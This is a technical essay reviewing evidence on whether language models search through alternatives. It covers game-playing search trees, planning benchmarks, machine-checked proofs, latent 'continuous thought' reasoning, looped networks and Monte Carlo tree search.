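In the 24 game, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another repeated the same loop 90 times until it used up its token budget. Each model's own text contained a record of its earlier attempts, but neither model used it.

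In Lu and colleagues' clearest measurement, models had to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. A methodical solver finds all 12 orderings of A, A, B, C by fixing the first item, then the second, and backtracking through the rest. All six models, including OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell sooner for smaller models. This is good evidence that models of early 2025 failed to keep track of what they had covered. But the task can't distinguish a failure to search from a general decline in performance over long outputs, because the answer gets longer as the number of orderings grows.

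### Search trees from a board game

*The Illusion of Thinking* and the audit both judge a trace by its steps. A more demanding test is whether those steps affect the final choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 grid. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is much rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorized good moves.

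Chen and colleagues had 27 models play each other, four games for every pair. Fourteen of the models provided their complete reasoning, which gave 9,696 traces. GPT-5 then turned each trace into a tree, in which each first move the player considered became a branch, each reply it expected became a branch of that branch, and so on. Chen and colleagues also built trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as these in 98.6 per cent of cases and matched them entirely in 75 per cent.

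The trees are wide and very shallow. The maximum depth, averaged over each model's turns, ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, with a mean of 1.78 across models. Earlier research estimated that people playing the same game search 4 to 6 moves deep, and that better players search deeper. The 140 traces analysed by hand contain 800 first moves but only 186 replies by the opponent. On average, a trace contains about six first moves and one or two replies in total. A methodical search to depth two would have looked for the opponent's best reply to each first move.

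Models that searched more also won more. This also held within model families, and when Chen and colleagues ran a single model at two levels of effort. But the benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. Once they controlled for the number of first moves, search depth no longer predicted the win rate, though a comparison of 14 models could easily miss a modest effect.

#### Choosing without the deeper branches

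To find out how the trees influenced the models' moves, Chen and colleagues fitted several rules to those moves. The rules all score positions the same way, by counting each side's unblocked lines of two, three and four pieces and adding a little extra for central squares. They differ in how they use the deeper branches.

Suppose a trace considers moves X and Y. The position right after X scores 3, but the opponent's best reply brings it down to −5. The position after Y scores 1, and the best reply brings it down to 0. The *myopic* rule uses only the first score. The *full-tree* rule assumes that each side will play its best move and passes the resulting score back up the tree. A third rule mixes the two, with a weight γ on the deeper branches:

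value = (1 − γ) × score right after the move + γ × value after the best reply.

| Rule | Value of X | Value of Y | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 1 | X |
| Mixed, γ = 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | X |
| Mixed, γ = 0.44 | −0.52 | 0.56 | Y |
| Full-tree (γ = 1) | −5 | 0 | Y |

The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right in 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule in 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people, by contrast, a rule with tree search predicted moves better.

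An appendix uses a more general way of scoring positions. γ was still zero for ten models, but it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. As the example shows, 0.44 is enough to change a decision. So for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, its choices probably depended partly on what it had written about later moves.

The myopic rule also accounts for some future threats. If the opponent has three in a line with an open end after X, the opponent will win on the next move, and this pattern lowers the score even though the rule doesn't examine any replies. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more games. Recognising threats by their patterns gives a player some of the benefit of look-ahead, much as it does for grandmasters.

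#### Cutting parts out of the reasoning

A good fit doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused the choice, so Chen and colleagues also deleted certain paragraphs from the traces of three models. They gave each model the shortened reasoning as if the model had written it, then made it choose a move immediately. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Deleted from the trace | How often the move changed |
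|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| The final decision and the largest rejected branch | 0.0 to 1.2% |
| The final decision and the whole branch of the chosen move | 32.0 to 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5 to 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 2.1 to 3.7% |

The third row is fairly strong evidence that the text matters, because deleting the chosen branch often changed the move, while deleting a rejected one made almost no difference. But the models still picked the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of cases after its whole branch was deleted. They could evidently reach it from the rest of the text, such as the opening survey of threats, or from their own forward passes.

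Chen and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the deeper look-ahead hardly matters. But a model that has worked through several replies may sum up with "so this move is too risky" in a paragraph that mentions only the first move. The experimenters would have kept that paragraph, and with it the result of the look-ahead they had deleted. The test therefore shows that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis when it chooses a move, but not that the analysis had no influence on the choice.

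The comparison with people also needs care. Researchers had no written record of what the human players considered, so they inferred search depth by fitting a model to the players' moves. For language models, they counted only the moves that the models wrote down. The tests with star graphs and chained facts showed that a language model can take several dependent steps in a single forward pass, and those steps would not appear in the tree. The study also had to leave out models that show only summaries of their reasoning, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

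Even so, this is the best evidence so far about how models search in text, because it connects the search to the decision. The models considered and evaluated alternatives but seldom followed them far, and what they found deeper in the search seems to have affected their moves much less than it should have.

### Planning with the names removed

Critics have relied on planning problems more than on any other test. Belle and Marcus cite results from 2022, and Saba concluded that deep networks would never plan. More recent results are very different.

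*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with dedicated search programs. The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Each problem lists the objects, the permitted actions, the starting situation and the goal in a formal language, and a program checks whether the proposed plan works. The models couldn't use tools. The search programs, which included two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes for each problem. The researchers later extended the study to newer models.

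Corrêa and colleagues tested for recall by replacing every name with a random string, so that a model can't tell from the words whether it is loading a truck or stacking blocks. The search programs ignore names, so their scores stay the same.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best search program | 234 | 234 |
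| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 fits the recall premise very well, since it solved none of the problems without the familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer without them. It used more tokens on the disguised versions, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536, whereas the models Apple tested reasoned less when the puzzles became hard.

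Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure even with every name removed. It never recognised the other four. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't, so recognition doesn't seem to explain the high score.

PlanBench, an older and easier set of problems whose block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks, is close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, averaged 97 per cent on four sets, including two disguised ones. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but solved more than 90 per cent of every set when the researchers added other planning agents. The ability to solve these problems is recent and still varies between models.

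These results refute the claim that networks can't plan, if planning means producing plans that work. They are weaker evidence about whether the models search. In Blocksworld, which had up to 477 blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and never requires choosing between branches, though its plans are longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues also found that the models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In one of these, Spanner, three models solved all 45 problems, while the best search program solved 38.

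Sokoban, which has no such easy recipe, was harder for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 levels, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Two results don't fit this pattern. Gemini did better than any of the search programs in Floortile, where robots can trap themselves by painting the floor around them, and it missed nine lift-scheduling problems that all the search programs solved, even though those have an easy recipe. Still, much of the progress probably comes from finding a general procedure that makes search unnecessary. As with Newell and Simon's equation, a solver that uses such a procedure is neither searching nor recalling a stored answer.

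### Proofs that nobody could have retrieved

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

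The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is even more relevant to search. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods take fewer, but according to the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow (October 2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

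The recall premise in its simple form can't account for this, because no proof of either result existed for a model to retrieve. The models surely recombined known techniques, as mathematicians do, and a defender could count that as recall. But if recall includes assembling known techniques into a proof that experts had failed to find, the premise no longer predicts that networks will fail on new problems, and that prediction made it a serious objection.

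The proofs reveal much less about method. A finished proof is like the path S→B→D→G in the small graph from the beginning, which is the same whether the solver went through A, C and E first or turned towards B at once. The length of a proof doesn't show how much searching went into it. Five days after the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 76,000-line version appeared, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Knowing how much a person contributed doesn't help much either, because an algorithm that a model finds without human input could come from a careful search, a long series of disconnected attempts or a sudden good idea.

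A solver that keeps no record of its attempts can still do well if something reliable checks them. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 50,000 independent attempts will include a success more than 99 per cent of the time. But the attempts have to be good. A proof that depended on 50 two-way choices would take around 10¹⁵ unguided attempts. The models must therefore have had very good guidance about which steps were promising. That guidance could have come from learned patterns, from look-ahead inside a forward pass or from comparing approaches in writing.

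The 3-SAT result is itself a way of avoiding search, since the new algorithm needs far fewer steps than the hypothesis allowed. Newell and Simon's domino problem can likewise be solved by counting colours instead of enumerating a huge number of arrangements. A system that can find such shortcuts has an ability that the older search programs lacked, even if it would lose its place while listing the orderings of ten letters.

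Finding a proof requires only one path that works, while listing every ordering or showing that a puzzle has no solution requires covering every possibility. Many proofs also contain long case analyses that must be complete, but the proof checker Lean rejects a proof that omits a case. A model can therefore use Lean to detect that a case is missing without keeping a reliable record itself.

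## Can a model search in vectors instead of words?

A model that reasons in text has to choose a token at the end of every forward pass. If it gives "A" a probability of 60 per cent and "B" 40 per cent, and then writes "A", the next pass starts from the vector for "A", which contains no information about how likely "B" was. In latent reasoning, the model instead carries its intermediate steps in vectors and writes words only when it answers. Some researchers hope that one vector can hold several branches of a search at once. If they are right, the blending that critics object to is useful for search.

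### Feeding the last vector back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed the best-known method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Coconut uses the model's final vector, which they call a continuous thought, as the next input, where an ordinary model would use the embedding of the chosen token. After a fixed number of thoughts, a marker token switches the model back to writing text. Each thought takes one forward pass, the same as a written token.

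The model first learns to write out all the reasoning steps. In the next stage, a continuous thought replaces the first written step. Later stages replace the first two steps, then the first three, until no written steps remain. For arithmetic, two thoughts replace each step. Training scores only the remaining text, so a thought can contain anything that helps to predict the text after it.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on school arithmetic and on ProsQA, a logic task they designed to require search. A ProsQA question lists invented facts, such as that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, and asks whether Rex, who is a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. Answering means finding which of two vertices is reachable from Rex in a graph with many misleading branches.

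| Method | ProsQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with blank "pause" tokens as thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |

Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points on ProsQA. But the model that wrote its steps had learned only from examples of the correct route, with no dead ends or backtracking, so its low score doesn't show that text is a bad medium for search. The last two rows weaken the case for Coconut further, because nearly all of its gain on ProsQA came from the training stages and very little from the vector thoughts themselves.

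Hao and colleagues found evidence of search by interrupting the model after one or two thoughts and making it continue in words. In one example, the most probable of four possible next steps had a probability of 33 per cent after one thought. After two thoughts, the model gave 87 per cent to a concept reached through a different one of the four. It had apparently kept more than one branch open, as breadth-first search does.

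### Several branches in one vector

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with only two layers can search a graph this way. The task is to decide which of two candidate vertices can be reached from a start vertex. The example graph (S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, D→G) fits this task if we add an isolated vertex H and ask whether S leads to G or H.

Every vertex has a vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular. The first layer collects the source and target of each edge in the vector of a marker token that follows the edge in the prompt. The second layer compares the current thought with all the sources, and wherever a source is part of the thought, it adds that edge's target. A final step removes small values left over from imperfect attention and gives all the remaining vertices equal weight. If *V*_c is the set of vertices within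 *c* edges of the start, and **u**_v is the vector for vertex *v*, the thought after *c* steps is

**t**_c = (1/√|*V*_c|) Σ **u**_v, summed over all *v* in *V*_c.

The table compares these thoughts with a written depth-first search.

| Step | Continuous thought | Vertex written |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | S |
| 1 | (S + A + B)/√3 | A |
| 2 | (S + A + B + C + D)/√5 | C |
| 3 | (S + A + B + C + D + E + G)/√7 | E (dead end) |
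| 4 to 9 | Not needed | C, A, S, B, D, G |

In the first step, the thought S matches the sources of S→A and S→B, so the layer adds A and B. In the second step, A and B match the sources of A→C and B→D, so the layer adds C and D. After two steps, the written search has reached C but has not yet visited B. After the third step, the thought has a dot product of about 0.38 with G and 0 with H, so the model outputs G.

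In general, the number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter *D*, the greatest distance between any two connected vertices. The best result Zhu and colleagues cite for written steps with a fixed-depth transformer is on the order of *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of vertices. They didn't prove that writing needs that many, and Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first model needs fewer. It enters each vertex once and backs out of it at most once, so it writes fewer than 2*n* vertices. That model has to get bigger as graphs grow, but so do the vectors in Zhu and colleagues' proof. The advantage of thoughts therefore depends on the graph's shape. In a tree that branches in two at every vertex and has 1,023 vertices, nine thoughts reach every vertex, while a depth-first search may write about 2,000 vertices. On a single chain, both methods take the same number of steps.

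The thought records which vertices the search has reached, but not how it reached them. If the edges were A→D and B→C instead of A→C and B→D, the second thought would be the same. In its most precise sense, "soup" refers to this kind of loss. The loss is harmless here because the question is only whether a vertex is reachable, and the prompt still lists the edges. Like path merging, the method does the same work whatever it finds, so it doesn't meet the last criterion for methodical search.

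Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four steps, and it was almost always right. A 12-layer network that wrote out its steps was right 83 per cent of the time. In the first step, the two-layer network's attention to edges leaving reachable vertices averaged 2.12, and to other edges 0.04. By the fourth step, edges on the correct route received 2.23, while reachable edges overall received 0.29. The trained network therefore kept several branches but increasingly favoured the promising ones, which is closer to guided search than to the uniform search constructed in the proof.

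This preference may come from training, which always used the correct route, although the network ended up with a similar strategy when Zhu and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen frontier vertices instead. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) suggests why training preserves several branches. In a simplified version of the network, the score that draws a thought to matching edges stays bounded during training, which keeps the best-matching branch from getting all the weight.

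### Do the thoughts do any work?

Researchers can test whether a model uses its thoughts by removing them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on several versions of GPT-2, including one trained with CODI. That method trains a model's thoughts to match the internal activations of a model that writes out its steps. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) also reports tests on small networks trained from scratch.

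| Model | Task | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Coconut | ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 with pause tokens | ProsQA | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Two-layer network trained from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-2 with Coconut | Arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2 with CODI | Arithmetic | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Hao and colleagues designed a task to show search, but GPT-2 does not need its thoughts to solve it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the final answer already dominated the model's predictions before the first thought. They conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it from thought to thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, confirmed this with a fairer comparison, using models trained on the same data to answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after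 reasoning through thoughts. On two logic tasks, the Coconut models scored exactly the same with thoughts as without them.

GPT-2 might still search while it processes the question. It has 12 layers, and three rounds of path merging would cover any route in ProsQA. But that search would happen in an ordinary forward pass.

Hao and colleagues' probabilities don't settle the question either. Aswal and colleagues found the same breadth-first pattern in the model with pause tokens, which doesn't feed vectors back. When they mixed other stages at random into each stage of Coconut's training, the pattern reversed, even though the model still fed its vectors back. So the pattern seems to come from the training stages.

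The best evidence for search in thoughts comes from the small networks trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that each thought gave most weight to the correct next vertex and some to its wrong neighbours. Removing the thoughts cut accuracy to 13.8 per cent, but this fall overstates how much they contribute. Guessing between the two candidates would score 50 per cent, so the removal evidently also left the network in a situation it couldn't handle.

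These networks need wide vectors, which makes sense if a single vector has to hold a whole frontier. A two-layer network with vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0 per cent, while a 12-layer network with vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4 per cent, though both had about 15 million parameters. Removing the thoughts from the narrower network lowered its score by only about two points, so it had hardly been using them.

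#### Why pretrained models commit early

Ordinary pretraining seems to work against superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no further training and feeds a reasoning model a weighted average of word vectors instead of one word. In QwQ-32B, the averaged input produced almost the same activations as the single most likely word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 would mean the same direction). One reason is that the top word usually had nearly all the weight. But when they gave another model, Pythia-1B, equal blends of several words, its last layers still settled on one. This tendency grew during pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting one particular next token.

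Larger models trained with Coconut also make little use of their thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between different questions in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The accuracy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters stayed at 61 per cent. Swapping written steps reduced its accuracy from 63 to 43 per cent, so the written steps clearly influenced the answers, even though many of these questions may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

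Zhang and colleagues also trained Coconut on data in which 75 per cent of the right answers were option C. About 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30 per cent for a model trained on balanced data. In another test, they added passages related to the right answer during training. The model then scored almost 100 per cent when a passage pointed to the right answer, 13 per cent when there was no passage, and close to zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. Reasoning in vectors doesn't protect a model from learning shortcuts. But a model that wrote out its steps might have learned the same ones, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train such a model on the biased data for the same length of time.

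Better training can make a model depend on its continuous thoughts. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes two changes to Coconut: reusing examples from earlier stages, and scoring only the next step in the early stages so the model doesn't keep seeing the final answer. After both changes, disrupting the thoughts greatly reduced accuracy on ProsQA. The shortcut therefore came from how Hao and colleagues trained the model and isn't inherent to continuous thoughts.

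#### Arithmetic without branches

A model's thoughts matter more in arithmetic. In one problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted Coconut's thoughts into words, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order. For problems that models answered correctly, the researchers could recover complete, correct working up to 65 to 93 per cent of the time.

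This is good evidence of reasoning in vectors, but Carmen's problem has no branches to search. Giving the model more thoughts doesn't help much. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic was 32.65 per cent with both six and 21 thoughts.

The thoughts also do not form a simple chain. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero. In several models, this changed 10 to 20 per cent of the arithmetic answers, and sometimes more, depending on which thought was removed. Early thoughts often influenced the last ones directly, while written steps mainly influenced the next step.

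### Running the same layers again

A model can also gain serial depth by running some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-parameter language model of this kind, called Huginn. It has two opening layers, a repeated block of four layers, and two closing layers. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates that 32 repetitions give it an effective depth of 132 layers. More repetitions improved Huginn's results on reasoning tests, up to a computational load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model.

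Looping weakens the critics' argument that a model does a fixed amount of work per token, because the number of steps is no longer fixed by the number of layers. But the extra steps may not be search. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn's repeated layers during arithmetic and found little evidence of them. Huginn also did much better when it wrote out its steps. The study didn't use activation patching, so it could have missed results stored in a form that its methods couldn't detect.

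Zhu, Wang and colleagues also trained looped models, called Ouro, in a ByteDance-led project described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that running extra loops when answering doesn't reliably improve looped models, and that the problem is especially pronounced in Ouro.

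#### Small networks that revise whole answers

The most striking results for looping come from puzzles. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, has only 27 million parameters and trains on about 1,000 examples of a task. Its two small modules, one updating more often than the other, repeatedly revise a complete answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid or a route through a 30-by-30 maze. HRM's developers reported a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

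*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize, the organisation behind that test, then ran HRM on hidden puzzles and removed parts of the design to see which mattered. According to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of those tests, HRM scored 32 per cent on the hidden puzzles. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the two-module design. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, which feeds the network's answer back for further revision.

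*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that HRM and other looped networks steadily reduced the number of wrong cells in their answers over 16 rounds, while networks without the loop stayed above 30.

It is unclear whether this revision is search. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one empty cell, which needs no search. Its training assumes that a finished answer will stay the same in further rounds, but this isn't always true. They found that HRM tends to reach the right answer suddenly, in one critical round, and that it can settle on a wrong answer instead. They call this guessing. The steady improvement in the other study may be an average over many puzzles that each improve suddenly at different times. HRM revises one complete answer at a time, and neither study shows it keeping a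 list of the answers it has rejected.

A simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model, did better. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, more than DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. But *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that it reached most of its final accuracy in the first round of revision. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points, and the model solved nothing when the researchers replaced a puzzle's identification code with a blank or random one. Repeated reasoning therefore accounts for much less of the model's ARC-AGI score than its name suggests.

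### Latent look-ahead

Sudoku shows why a model might need to look ahead before it writes. Suppose the first empty cell of a 4-by-4 puzzle could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only hold 3. Then the first cell must be 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to choose the first cell's value before it writes the later one.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers at Apple to work out such consequences in vectors first. As in Coconut, the model feeds its final vector back several times. But here the first latent vector is trained to predict the next token, the second the token after that, and so on. The latent vectors can also attend to one another in both directions, so what the model works out about a later cell can change its prediction for an earlier one. The model writes its next token only after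 computing these vectors.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9-by-9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7-by-7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

More layers can't explain the gain, because an ordinary network with 32 layers reached only 80 per cent on the small Sudokus. The separate targets seem to matter a lot, since the network did worse when Noci and colleagues kept the latent steps but gave only the last one a target. The targets give the network credit for partial progress, which the models in *The Depth Ceiling* didn't get.

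In the small puzzles, Noci and colleagues found that the first latent vector moved from a mixture of digits towards a single one as the model added latent steps. The network evidently represents several candidate digits at first and then narrows them down. It may be eliminating digits by the rules of Sudoku, since Noci and colleagues didn't show it trying a digit, reaching a contradiction and going back. An ordinary backtracking program solves every 9-by-9 Sudoku, while this network failed on almost two thirds of them.

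The method hasn't transferred well to language models so far. Noci and colleagues added look-ahead to two pretrained models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and got mixed results that were roughly on par with those of ordinary training overall.

### Use in current models, and what follows for the critique

None of the models trained for latent reasoning in these studies is a widely used assistant, and the largest trained with Coconut had 8 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues noted in 2025 that mainstream reasoning models get their extra computation by producing more tokens, and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, works this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them loop their layers or feed vectors back as input.

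Developers have practical reasons to prefer text. Training Coconut with six thoughts takes seven forward passes one after another, which gives up some of the parallel processing that makes transformers efficient to train. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that loops also increase delay and memory use, because each loop adds another full pass through the shared layers and standard software stores separate keys and values for each one.

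Still, the results are evidence against the premise that dense vectors leave a network with nothing to search over. Zhu and colleagues prove that a single vector can hold several alternatives and that a fixed rule can extend all of them at once. Small networks trained from scratch appear to learn something similar, though only on graph problems with a few steps. There is no convincing evidence that pretrained language models do this.

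If latent search becomes practical, the objection that people can't read a network's steps will become more serious. Anyone reading a written search can see that the model tried C and E before B. In a latent search, the corresponding thought is a list of numbers, and decoding it into S, A, B, C and D requires knowing the vector for each vertex. That is easy in a small graph, but for an open-ended problem nobody has a complete list of possible states to compare a thought with.

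## What does an explicit search program add to a learned network?

Developers can build a search system in which an ordinary program handles the branches and a neural network only evaluates them. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program today, combines a neural network with a tree of legal moves in this way. The tree keeps the alternatives separate and records them reliably, whether or not the network could have done either by itself.

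### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so a program has to concentrate on the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search is one way to do this. Early versions judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), instead used a network that, for any position, gives each legal move a prior probability and estimates who will win.

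For every move in the tree, the program stores the prior *P*, the number of visits *n*, and the average value *Q* of the positions it has reached through that move. Each round starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest

*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*),

where *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network likes and the program has rarely tried.

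Suppose there are three moves, *c* is 1, and the program has made nine visits. Values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Score this round | Score next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 2, then 3 | 0.55, then 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

B has the highest score, so the program follows it, chooses a reply for the opponent by the same formula, and continues until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. It adds that position and runs the network on it. Suppose the network values the position at only 0.20 because the opponent's reply is strong. The program passes this number back up the path, and B's average falls from 0.55 to 0.43. In the next round A has the highest score, so the program follows A. After a fixed number of rounds (1,600 per move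 when AlphaGo Zero was training), the program can play the move with the most visits.

This meets all five criteria for methodical search, but the network still strongly influences what the program finds. If the network gives a winning move a prior of 0.001 and the program counts unvisited moves as worth 0, it won't try that move in the first 250,000 rounds as long as A's average stays at 0.50.

### The same network with and without the tree

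AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network chose moves alone. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), so the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Even without search, the network's rating was close to that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion.

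The large gap between the network's play with and without search is more surprising because the network learned from search throughout its training. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and after each game the training moved the network's priors towards the visit counts from the search. If the search visited B more often than A, the network would learn to give B the higher prior in such positions. The improved network then guided a better search, which supplied better training targets.

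The same effect appears on a smaller scale in chess. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared several chess-playing systems, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, both with and without search.

| Player | Searches a tree? | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1,620 | 61.0% |
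| AlphaZero, position values only | No | 1,853 | 82.1% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2,299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | Yes | 2,502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16, short time limit | Yes | 2,706 | 99.1% |

### Learning the engine's judgements

The third row is the strongest argument for leaving out the search tree. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a given move. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating. It does not explicitly examine the opponent's replies.

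This is amortisation on a huge scale, with Stockfish doing the searching in advance. When neither used search, the new network beat AlphaZero's by almost 450 Elo points. Much of the playing strength that people had attributed to search can therefore come from a better-trained network.

"Grandmaster-level" refers to the network's rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Fast games give people little time to search, which probably helps an opponent that doesn't need to. The network also had trouble finishing games. When many moves win easily, their predicted values are all close to 100 per cent, and a player that chooses afresh each turn may never reach checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues handled this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five all looked certain to win.

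### Solving puzzles by getting closer

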